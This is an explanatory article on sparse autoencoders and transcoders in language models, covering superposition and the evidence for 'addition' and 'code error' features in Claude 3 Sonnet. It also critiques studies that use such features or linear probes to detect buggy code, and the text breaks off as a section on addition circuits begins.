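# Features for Functions in Language Models: What They Show and How Far They Can Be Read

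## What is a feature, and when does it stand for a function?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks. Much of its recent work on language models relies on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate units called features. Researchers collect the text on which a feature is active and try to name what the examples share. Often they name a feature after a thing or a topic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science. Other features are named after operations, such as adding two numbers. These names are harder to check, because a text that contains an addition also contains a plus sign, some numbers and often a sum, and the feature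 could be responding to any of them instead of the addition itself.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol such as "+". For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, called the activation, and updates it layer by layer. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a score (a logit) for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. The activation has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models used for early SAE experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

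Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a standard transformer each layer has two components. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list by itself. Neither component overwrites the list; each adds its own output to it. If h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

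h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running total is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every component reads from the stream and adds to it, so the activation at any layer is the token's starting list plus everything the components so far have written, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Since the activation is a sum of contributions, it is at least reasonable to hope that it can also be written as a sum of meaningful pieces.

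### More directions than dimensions

The single entries of the list, the neurons, are mostly poor candidates for the pieces, because neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect single entries to be meaningful, because one could rotate all the axes and adjust the weights that follow to compensate, which would change the entries without changing the model's outputs.

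So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries, and the strength of a concept is how far the activation extends along that pattern. The usual example uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this linear representation hypothesis, on which some concepts are directions, from a strong form, on which all of them are. The evidence supports the weak form, but the strong form has well-documented counterexamples, some of them in arithmetic.

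A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than its activation has entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network can also use directions that are *almost* at right angles. The number of these grows exponentially with n, but using them causes some confusion between them. The paper called this superposition and demonstrated it by training a tiny network to store five input quantities in two dimensions, varying how often each quantity was non-zero. When all five were usually non-zero, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

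Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so a concept strongly present along one direction also produces a small positive or negative reading along its neighbours. If concepts rarely occur together, this interference is rarely serious. Setting small or negative readings to zero can remove much of what remains.

This account of large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that dictionary methods like those described next can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Interpretable features from an SAE are therefore weaker evidence for superposition than they might seem.

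### The sparse autoencoder

In this literature, "feature" can mean a single neuron, a direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, or a node in a diagram of a computation (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). From here on, a feature is one learned unit of an SAE or of its close relative, the transcoder. A concept is what a person names when describing a feature, and the two may not match.

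An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a strength for each feature. For feature i,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of weights as long as the activation, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up", bᵢ is a constant called the bias, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths alone. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and the rebuilt activation is

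x̂ = d₀ + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

with d₀ a constant list. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over very many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength in use and is weighted by λ. Each strength is multiplied by the length of dᵢ because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking all strengths and lengthening all directions to match, without changing the reconstruction. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths on each token.

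This loss does not measure meaning, but researchers hope that a sparse description of the activation will also be interpretable. Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

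A transcoder has the same parts and the same kind of loss as an SAE, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input. For an MLP, the error term is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². An SAE thus breaks up a state of the model, while a transcoder sparsely approximates one step of its computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that this helps with tracing mechanisms, because the direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's strength, which depends on the text, times a fixed number that depends only on the weights. A later variety, the cross-layer transcoder, takes in one MLP's input and, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it, learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all the MLPs downstream.

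### A dictionary of three features in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three rows as the decoder, as in the early SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, and all constants are zero.

For the activation (−1.2, −1.6), features 1 and 2 give −1.2 and −1.6, which ReLU turns into 0, and feature 3 gives 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, −0.8), which is exactly the original activation. A dictionary with the directions (−1, 0) and (0, −1) could also rebuild this point exactly, but with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8 instead of 2. The sparsity penalty is larger for the higher total, so training pushes towards the single direction.

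When feature 1 is present at strength 3 and feature 3 at strength 2, the activation is (3, 0) + (−1.2, −1.6) = (1.8, −1.6). The encoder returns 1.8 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and 0.2 for feature 3. The readings for features 1 and 3 are too low because of interference. The dot product of their directions is −0.6, so each feature lowers the other's reading by 0.6 times its own strength, giving 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If feature 3 were labeled "addition", a researcher would conclude from this token that addition was nearly absent. With a bias of −0.3, which training may introduce to suppress small false readings, the reading for feature 3 would be 0.

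A separate encoder helps only in part. If its rows for features 1 and 3 are (1, −0.75) and (0, −1.25), the same activation gives exactly 3 and 2. But the value for feature 3 is then too low whenever feature 2 is also present.

The strengths can still be recovered in this example. Of all the non-negative strengths that rebuild (1.8, −1.6), the combination 3, 0, 2 has the smallest total, so a procedure that searched for the smallest total on every token would find it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap more generally. In theoretical models, a single linear map that reads back every combination of non-zero features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in how many are non-zero at once, while a search for the sparsest solution needs only a linear number, up to a logarithmic factor. In other arrangements, some information is lost.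 If three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, a ReLU decoder recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone, but if all three are equally strong, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish this from an activation with no active features.

### Five things near "x + y"

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify as the same across contexts. A functional concept is a concept of an operation, which maps inputs to outputs. Addition, for example, maps 3 and 4 to 7, and 20 and 5 to 25, whether it is written in digits, in words or in a program. A feature for addition should therefore be active across notations and numbers, but not when the same numbers appear in a subtraction.

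If a feature is strongly active wherever a text contains something like "x + y", at least five interpretations fit, and their predictions differ only on other text.

| What the feature tracks | Also active on | Silent on |
|---|---|---|
| The plus sign | "C++", a grade of A+, a phone number with +44 | "the sum of x and y" |
| The topic of arithmetic | "x − y", a page on long division | a job advert that asks for C++ |
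| The operation of adding | "the sum of x and y", "five more than two" | "x − y", "C++" |
| A named function that adds | the name "total" in a program where total(x, y) returns the sum | "3 + 4" in a letter |
| The result | for 3 + 4: "10 − 3", "seven" | "3 + 5" |

The named function is the easiest to confuse with the operation, and this applies to the best-known case, the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for functions that perform addition. No addition need be taking place at the word "total" in a program, but the model has to work out from an earlier definition that this name stands for something that adds. A model could know this about a function without using the same feature when it does addition itself.

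*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes what activates a feature from what the feature writes to the residual stream, and either may be interpretable without the other. For example, a feature might activate on the plus sign and write something that raises the logits of plausible sums. Labeling it "plus sign" would describe its input well but its role in the computation poorly.

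These readings are hard to separate in ordinary text because sign, topic, operation and result tend to occur together. If two underlying features always occur together in the data, training for reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Addition is not that extreme a case, since plus signs also appear in "C++", but there is another reason to expect a feature to track the sign rather than the operation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified case in which an activation is the sum of one stable cue, always in the same direction, and a richer part that varies over k − 1 other directions. Even with a perfect dictionary, the sparsity penalty suppresses the varied part, and the upper bound on what remains shrinks exponentially as k − 1 grows, whereas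 the cue is comparatively easy to keep. A plus sign is about as stable a cue as text offers, while an addition can be set up in many ways.

Their experiment supports this for a related concept, reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and non-reasoning text, the method earlier studies had used to find "reasoning features". They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text with no reasoning in it. Between 45% and 90% of the features became active. For those that stayed inactive, a language model wrote further counterexamples and paraphrases, and none of the features passed this second test. "Reasoning" is a much vaguer concept than addition, so the percentages may not apply to addition features, but the criteria do. A genuine feature for an operation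 should be active where the operation occurs, stay inactive on text that merely contains the associated tokens, and stay active when the wording changes but the operation doesn't.

### Four claims about a feature

Even if a feature passes all of that, it would still be unclear what the model does with it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that people make four different claims about features, often without saying which one they mean. The review grades the evidence for each claim.

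| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description predicts when the feature is active | A label that rests on selected examples | Correct predictions on unseen text, with and without the concept | Hard near-misses and counterexamples; the label also tells the feature apart from similar ones |
| The feature helps predict an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Generalisation and calibration tests, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for leaked answers |
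| Changing the feature changes behaviour | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a look at other abilities | Baselines with equal tuning; robustness, side effects and persistence |
| The model itself uses the feature to compute | The feature is active at the right time, or outputs change in an uncontrolled test | A targeted change has the predicted effect | Controlled changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other possible routes |

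Testing a description means checking its specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, and its sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. A feature's strongest examples give evidence only about specificity, and only at strong activity. They don't show failures of sensitivity, like feature 3 dropping to 0.2 in the two-dimensional dictionary, because they leave out the places where the feature was weak or inactive. The right-hand columns of the "x + y" table provide some of the near-misses that the stronger evidence requires.

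A feature might also help predict whether a model will get a sum right. A good prediction is useful whatever the feature means, but how much the feature adds depends on how well other methods predict. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, in which a classifier using SAE features of the open model Gemma-2-9B did no better than one using the raw activations. Peng and colleagues respond that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, which is roughly the task of someone asking what a model represents while it adds. Even a perfect prediction would not show whether any later layer uses the information in the feature.

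Researchers change a feature during a run by setting its strength to a chosen value (steering) or to zero (ablation), then observe the output. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so swapping in the rebuilt version alters the model even if no feature is changed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference made by the edit to the original activation h: if z is the list of strengths before the edit and z′ the list after it, the new activation is h + D(z′ − z), where D holds the feature directions. An edit that changes no strengths then leaves the model unchanged.

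Several definitions of representation require no more than this. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites Freiesleben's definition, in which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. Barez and colleagues likewise require that a feature be predictive and causally relevant. A feature can meet both conditions even if the model does not normally use it to reach its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small numerical example of this, based on earlier work by Makelov and colleagues.

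Suppose an activation has three entries and the output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the activation is (2, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On input B the activation is (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. The outputs differ because of the third entry. The first entry also differs between A and B but doesn't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is 0 on both inputs. If we copy A's value along the direction that combines the first two entries equally into B, B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The direction distinguishes the two inputs, and changing the activation along it changes the output as predicted, although the model never used it. The edit works by using the difference in the first entry to change the second. A feature with this direction and the label "adds" would have passed both a test of its description and a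 steering test.

Tests can also miss a feature that the model uses. If a model has two routes to the same sum, ablating a feature on one of them may change nothing. So the strongest evidence in the last row of the table includes a search for other routes, both those that an edit might open up and those that might hide its effect.

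## Which features for code functions and code errors have been found, and how were they tested?

Code is a good place to look for functional concepts because a researcher can change one letter of a function and know exactly how its behaviour changes, which is rarely possible with prose. Templeton and colleagues searched code for this reason, and two of the features they found in May 2024 became the best-known examples of their kind. These features, 1M/697189 for addition and 1M/1013764 for errors in code, come from the smallest of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has about 1 million features.

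### The addition feature

In Python, "def bar(x, y):" starts the definition of a function named bar, and a later "bar(1, 2)" runs it on 1 and 2. Programmers use bar as a placeholder name, so it gives no clue to what the function does. The addition feature was active on "bar" when the definition returned x + y, but not when it returned x * y. It was also active at the end of the definition of any function that adds.

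A second pair of programs made the task harder. Each defined three functions: foo, which added; goo, which multiplied; and bar, which just passed its inputs to one of the other two. The feature was active when bar called foo, but not when it called goo. The two programs differed by a single letter, and both contained a plus sign and a multiplication sign. To tell them apart, a model has to link bar to the function it calls, and that function to what it returns.

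These tests concern when the feature is active. To find out whether Claude 3 Sonnet uses it, Templeton and colleagues computed attributions, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's preference for one next token over another. A feature's attribution is the rate at which the gap between the two tokens' logits changes as the activation moves along the feature's direction, multiplied by the feature's strength. When the model had to execute code containing an adding function, the addition feature had one of the ten largest attributions. An attribution is only a linear estimate of the effect of ablating a feature. On two other prompts, the researchers ablated every active feature and found a correlation of about 0.8 between the estimates and the measured effects. This supports the method fairly well, but they report no ablation of the addition feature itself.

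Templeton and colleagues tested the addition feature by clamping it to five times the highest strength seen in the SAE's training data. They asked the model for the output of a short program that prints foo(1, 2), where foo returns x * y. Normally the model answered 2 and explained the multiplication step by step. With the feature clamped, it answered 3 and explained that foo returns the sum of its arguments. The explanation matters because a feature that only raised the logit of "3" could have changed the answer without changing the explanation. They took this as evidence that the feature represents the addition the model is performing, and compared it to function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task it would otherwise need examples for.

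The table lists definitions of `bar` that would help to decide how far this evidence goes, with the published result where there is one.

| What bar returns | Does bar add numbers? | Is there a plus sign in bar or in the function it calls? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | yes | yes | active |
| x * y | no | no | inactive |
| foo(x, y), where foo returns x + y | yes | yes | active |
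| goo(x, y), where goo returns x * y | no | no | inactive |
| x − y | no | no | none |
| x + y, where x and y are pieces of text | no, it joins them | yes | none |
| sum([x, y]) | yes | no | none |
| x − (−y) | yes | no | none |
| the result of a loop that raises x by 1, y times | yes | yes | none |

The published evidence comes from a handful of short Python programs. In all four published cases, the second and third columns agree, so the feature could track either functions that add or functions whose definition leads back to a plus sign. Testing functions that join text with a plus sign, call sum() or subtract a negative number would separate these explanations, but the paper includes none of them. It also has no subtraction, so it only distinguishes adding from multiplying. A function that adds in a loop would show whether the feature follows what a function does when no line simply returns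 x + y.

These programs still rule out three of the five things that a feature near "x + y" might track. The feature doesn't track the plus sign alone, because it was active on a name with no sign next to it and inactive on bar in a program that contained a plus sign elsewhere. It doesn't track the topic of arithmetic, because it was inactive on multiplication. It also doesn't track only the result, because it is active at the end of a definition, before the program has supplied any numbers to add.

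The feature could still represent either the operation or the named function, and the activations favour the named function. All the published activations are on a function's name or at the end of its definition, and none are on "3 + 4" or "the sum of 3 and 4". Only the clamping result connects the feature to the act of adding, but it has another possible explanation. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token, including those in foo's definition, so the model may have treated foo as a function that adds and then added 1 and 2 the way it normally does small sums. The model's explanation that foo returns the sum of its arguments fits this account just as well. The evidence so far supports a label like "this function adds", but not "addition".

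### The code error feature

The first test of feature 1M/1013764 used a Python function that adds two arguments, left and right, but misspells "right" as "rihgt" in its last line. The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelled word on. It was also active on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, which looks quite different from the other two languages. This was the only concrete example Templeton and colleagues gave of a code feature that spans many languages. Other code features they examined were active on Python and similar languages such as Java, but not on distant ones such as Haskell.

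To test whether the feature only detects typos, the researchers put "rihgt" into an English request about street directions, and the feature was inactive. It was active on code errors that weren't typos, including 1 / 0 and a call that asks a function to print a message −1 times. The texts on which it was most active included code that writes past the end of an array, passes text to a function that expects a number, writes to an invalid memory address, or exits with an error code.

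There were three steering results:

- With correct code in the prompt and the feature clamped to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a function that works.
- With the misspelled variable in the prompt and the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model left out the error message that it would normally predict, and gave 3, the answer the program would have printed without the mistake.
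- With the same negative clamp and an extra ">>>" at the end of the prompt, which in Python's interactive mode invites a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

Templeton and colleagues note that the last result depends on details of the prompt.

For this feature too, the tests rule out the surface explanation, that it responds to typos. They also rule out that it responds to programming in general, since it became active at the mistake rather than at the start of the code. It is harder to tell whether the feature tracks the mistake or the error message that follows. Some examples suggest the error message. A program that exits with an error code is often working as intended, because that is how programs report failure, and all the steering results except the last concern whether an error message comes next. In the first, the model invented a message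 saying that Python cannot add two integers, which it can. The model had found nothing wrong with the function but wrote the kind of text that usually follows when something is wrong.

Other examples suggest that the feature responds to the mistake itself. It is active on Python code that asks for a message to be printed −1 times, which raises no error because the loop runs zero times, and on C code that writes past the end of an array, which often gives no error message either. The corrected function in the third result also suggests that the feature is linked to more than error messages. But the published tests do not include the most useful case, a program that runs without an error message and gives the wrong answer, such as a function called "add" that multiplies. Templeton and colleagues say that they have not shown the feature to cover all errors, and suspect that there are many features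 for different kinds.

A comparison with a simpler method slightly strengthens the steering results. For the code error feature and six others that had steered well, the researchers also built a direction by subtracting the average activation on one or two examples without the concept from the average on one or two examples with it. This direction steered about as well as the SAE feature for two of the seven concepts. For the other five, including code errors, only the SAE feature worked. The researchers add that simpler methods may do as well or better with more examples, so the test mostly shows how little data one needs once the dictionary exists.

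The same study used a different method to find a feature related to the code error feature. The researchers trained a classifier to separate a small set of secure and insecure programs by feature strengths, and used it to pick out feature 1M/570621. When they clamped this feature to five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. Without the clamp, the model did both correctly. The feature was also active on pictures of people bypassing security measures, which suggests that its concept is broader than code.

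Several of the study's caveats apply to all of these features. The researchers usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting behaviour. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while related features normally act together. At about 100 times a feature's maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as repeating one token. The specificity scores cover only four simpler features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researchers found sensitivity hard to measure. The addition and code error features are thus two hand-picked cases with good hand-made tests. The natural next step is to test such features on hundreds of programs that were not chosen with them in mind.

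### Predicting whether a model's code will work

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied code correctness in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google that has ready-made SAEs for all 26 layers. They used MBPP, a benchmark of 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and a line to start the solution. The model wrote one program per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did.

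They read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. There is no bug at that point, so the features cannot respond to one the way the Claude feature does. At best, the features can indicate how likely the model is to solve the problem, which might have as much to do with the problem's difficulty as with code errors.

Half of the problems served to choose the features. Tahimic and Cheng first removed every feature that was active on more than 2% of a sample of general text. To find features that predict the outcome, they compared strengths on prompts that led to correct and to wrong programs with a t-statistic:

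t = (μ_c − μ_w) / √(σ_c²/N_c + σ_w²/N_w)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero strengths, N is the number of programs, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. They selected the feature with the highest value in either direction. To find features for steering, they used a simpler score, the share of correct cases on which the feature was active minus the share of wrong cases. The best feature for correct code scored 0.221, which means it was active on about 22 percentage points more of the correct cases than of the wrong ones. This is far below 1, the score of a feature that is active on every correct case and no wrong ones.

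The search covered more than 400,000 features before filtering, and the largest of so many t-statistics would probably be above 4 by chance alone. The two selected features had t-statistics of 5.1 and 5.7, so the important evidence is their performance on the 40% of problems set aside for analysis. On those problems, Tahimic and Cheng report an F1 score of 0.821 for predicting wrong code and 0.504 for predicting correct code. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that are detected) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They conclude that models represent wrong code as a detectable anomaly but have no matching representation of correct code, and that the feature for wrong code could serve as an error alarm.

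The F1 scores do not support this, because F1 depends heavily on how common the predicted outcome is. About 70% of the programs were wrong, so a rule that always answers "wrong" has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82.

| Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of always giving this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This program will be wrong" | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.82 |
| "This program will be correct" | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.46 |

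If the held-out problems had the same pass rate as the rest, the alarm went off for about 98% of them. Only the feature for correct code, supposedly the failure, beat its trivial baseline, and only slightly. The AUROC is a fairer measure because it does not depend on how common errors are. It is the chance that a feature ranks a random case of the predicted kind above a random case of the other kind, and it was about 0.6 for both features, where guessing gives 0.5. The signal is weak, and there is no sign of an asymmetry between the two features.

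Two further results look less impressive when compared with always answering "wrong". When the researchers made the model's word choices more random, the F1 of the error-detecting feature rose from 0.821 to 0.986, which they took as evidence of robustness. But more randomness tends to produce more broken programs, and once 97% of programs are wrong, always answering "wrong" also has an F1 of 0.986. The feature kept an F1 of 0.772 in the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, but that model passed 38.4% of the problems, so always answering "wrong" would score 0.76.

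To interpret the features, Tahimic and Cheng looked at the tokens whose logits each feature raises most. For the error alarm feature, these were mostly forms of "None", Python's word for an empty value, along with some foreign-language tokens, from which they concluded that the feature detects null values and other irregularities. But these tokens show only the feature's effect on the output, and a feature that makes "None" more likely could be active for many reasons.

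Steering had a small but real effect. Adding 29 times the direction of the correct-code feature to the residual stream fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs. One was a function meant to count the letters in a word, which returned zero for every letter before steering and counted them afterward. The same steering broke 14.66% of the correct programs. Out of 1,000 problems, it would fix about 28 programs and break about 44, so the model would do worse overall. Tahimic and Cheng therefore suggest steering only when the error alarm goes off. With an alarm that goes off nearly every time, this would spare hardly any of the correct programs.

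Their strongest evidence that the model needs this direction came from removing it. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the direction, and 83.6% of the correct programs stopped working, against 19.0% when they removed the direction of a control feature. The output was often only a comment or nothing at all. This shows that the direction matters for writing Python, but not that it represents correctness. The tokens it raises most are spaces, tabs and comment marks. Python uses indentation to group lines, so a model that cannot produce it properly cannot write a working program, even if it has worked out how to solve the problem. Steering with the feature did repair a few programs in ways that go beyond layout, so layout may not fully explain the feature's effect.

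The corresponding feature for wrong code failed both tests. Steering with it needed ten times the strength and made the model repeat the digit 8, and steering with a control feature at that strength was just as destructive. Removing its direction repaired 2.2% of the wrong programs, compared with 5.5% for removing the control.

### Telling buggy functions from repaired ones

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, worked with finished code, which is closer to the setting of the Claude feature. Their data were pairs of Java functions, one with a bug and one after the repair. They ran each function through GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2B, both small open models, and recorded the strengths of SAE features at every layer. Then they kept the features that changed most between the two versions, measured for feature j as

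Δⱼ = average over all pairs of |strength on the buggy version − strength on the repaired version|

and trained a random forest, a classifier that lets many decision trees vote, to label single functions as buggy or repaired. Neither language model needed any further training, but the classifier did learn from labelled examples.

| Source of the bugs | Pairs | Functions in the test set (about) | Model | F1 |
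|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java, recent bugs from open-source projects | 90 | 36 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 |
| Defects4J, older bugs from 17 open-source projects | 488 | 195 | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, bugs inserted by hand or program into short exercises | 162 | 65 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 |

Melo and colleagues compared their classifiers with classical ones based on word counts and with three transformers, GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT, which they trained further on the same functions. They report that their classifiers beat these baselines, with the widest margin on GitBug-Java.

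These scores should be read with caution. Half of the functions are buggy, so labeling every function buggy would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as the score on HumanEval. The best score comes from a test set of about 36 functions, so one different answer changes the accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. The researchers also tried every layer and several numbers of features, and they describe only a training set and a test set, so the top score may partly result from picking the best of many attempts. On the smallest dataset, the transformers used for comparison had only about 144 functions to learn from, which is very few for networks with 110 to 345 million parameters.

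Testing the SAE itself would require a comparison with a classifier trained on the raw activations, which is missing. Without it, the scores show at most that the activations of these language models carry information about the bugs. Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on Gemma-2-9B for other tasks and found that splitting activations into features does not necessarily improve prediction.

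Even a perfect score would not show that any single feature represents "bug". Δⱼ ignores the sign of the change, so it ranks a feature highly even if repairs raise its strength half the time and lower it the other half. Such a feature is sensitive to edits, and "buggy" would be a poor label for it. Melo and colleagues show two features in detail, and one of them has a related problem. Feature 6111 of GPT-2 Small was strongest where a buggy function joins the parts of a database address. The bug is that the function adds a slash at the end even when no database name follows. The repaired function also joins the parts of an address, but puts the slash in a different place. On this evidence, "putting together a web address" fits the feature at least as well as "bug".

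Melo and colleagues themselves warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics, and that a yes-or-no task may overstate how well the features match the concept of a bug. Their classifiers also lost accuracy on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, though not always more than the baselines did.

General-purpose dictionaries may be weak on bugs because signs of bugs are faint and rare in a model's activations. *SAGE* (2026), which uses an SAE to isolate signs of security vulnerabilities in code, argues that this is true of vulnerabilities. An SAE trained only to rebuild the activation can ignore such signs with almost no increase in its error. This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that, for simple concepts such as cities and chemical elements, the rarer a concept was in the text, the larger a dictionary had to be before it contained a feature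 for it.

### Does one direction cover all bugs?

The 2026 work on bugs mostly uses linear probing, which finds a direction from labelled examples instead of from an SAE dictionary. A common version subtracts the average activation on wrong programs from the average on correct ones, then scores a new program by how far its activation extends along the difference. These directions are not SAE features, but they make it easier to test the same question of whether a model has one direction for "this code is wrong" that works on all sorts of programs.

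*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far of directions for code correctness, using four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each direction was used to pick the correct program out of four candidates, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The researchers tested 576 combinations of how to compute the direction, which tokens to read, how to word the prompt and which programs to learn from. With the best settings, directions learned from one part of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use external software libraries, picked the correct program for 71% to 77% of its other tasks. The best settings for BigCodeBench were not the best for HumanEval, and directions learned from other collections of problems did much worse. On BigCodeBench, the average over all settings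 fell from 52% to 35% with one of these collections and to 22% with another, which is no better than guessing.

Their second experiment bears directly on the Claude features. A correct program and a failed attempt usually differ in many ways besides the mistake, such as variable names, length and general approach, and a direction might pick up any of these. So Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one small fault into each of a set of correct programs, for example by changing a + b to a − b, and kept only the altered programs that failed their tests. They learned new directions from these pairs. On unseen pairs from the same source, the new directions distinguished the original from the faulty copy 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench. When used to choose among four independently written programs, the same directions were right 19.6% of the time, against 56.7% for directions learned from real failed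 attempts. Rewording the faulty programs without changing what they do made almost no difference. Part of the drop came from reading the wrong layer, but at the best layer the new directions were still about 25 points behind. On HumanEval the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

Spotting a fault in a copy of a correct program and judging a program on its own seem to be different abilities, at least for these directions. This matters for the code error feature, which Templeton and colleagues tested mainly on short programs with one deliberate mistake. Such tests are good at ruling out rival explanations, for the same reason that single-fault pairs are. But a feature can pass all of them and still be little help in telling whether an ordinary program, where any mistakes are unplanned, does what it should.

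A direction for bugs may also track whether the model judges code to be buggy, rather than whether it is. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) studied models that revise a program repeatedly, and found that they tend to see bugs in correct programs and break them while trying to fix them. Linear probes found a "buggy code" direction that matched the model's decision that something needed fixing. Steering towards it produced more edits, which repaired more broken programs and damaged more working ones, and steering away from it did the opposite. In Claude 3 Sonnet, clamping the code error feature to a high value made the model predict that working code would fail, as expected if the feature represents "there seems to be an error here". If that label is more accurate, the feature will misidentify errors wherever the model does.

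Data types may allow a cleaner test than bugs. A type is the kind of data a variable holds, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and in a language like Java a compiler checks types without anyone having to judge what the program is for. Templeton and colleagues mention features in Claude 3 Sonnet that track type signatures, the part of a definition that states which types a function takes and returns, but they test these features much less thoroughly than the addition feature. *TypeProbe* (2026) uses linear probes at each layer of several code models to find where in the residual stream type information sits and whether a probe for Java also works for Python. If it does, types, like code errors, would be a concept that models represent similarly across programming languages.

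## How do features carry out addition inside a model?

The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on functions that add, but it doesn't explain how a model gets from 36 and 59 to 95. Two Anthropic papers from March 2025 trace this calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and the basic case, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) follows the same features into other kinds of text.

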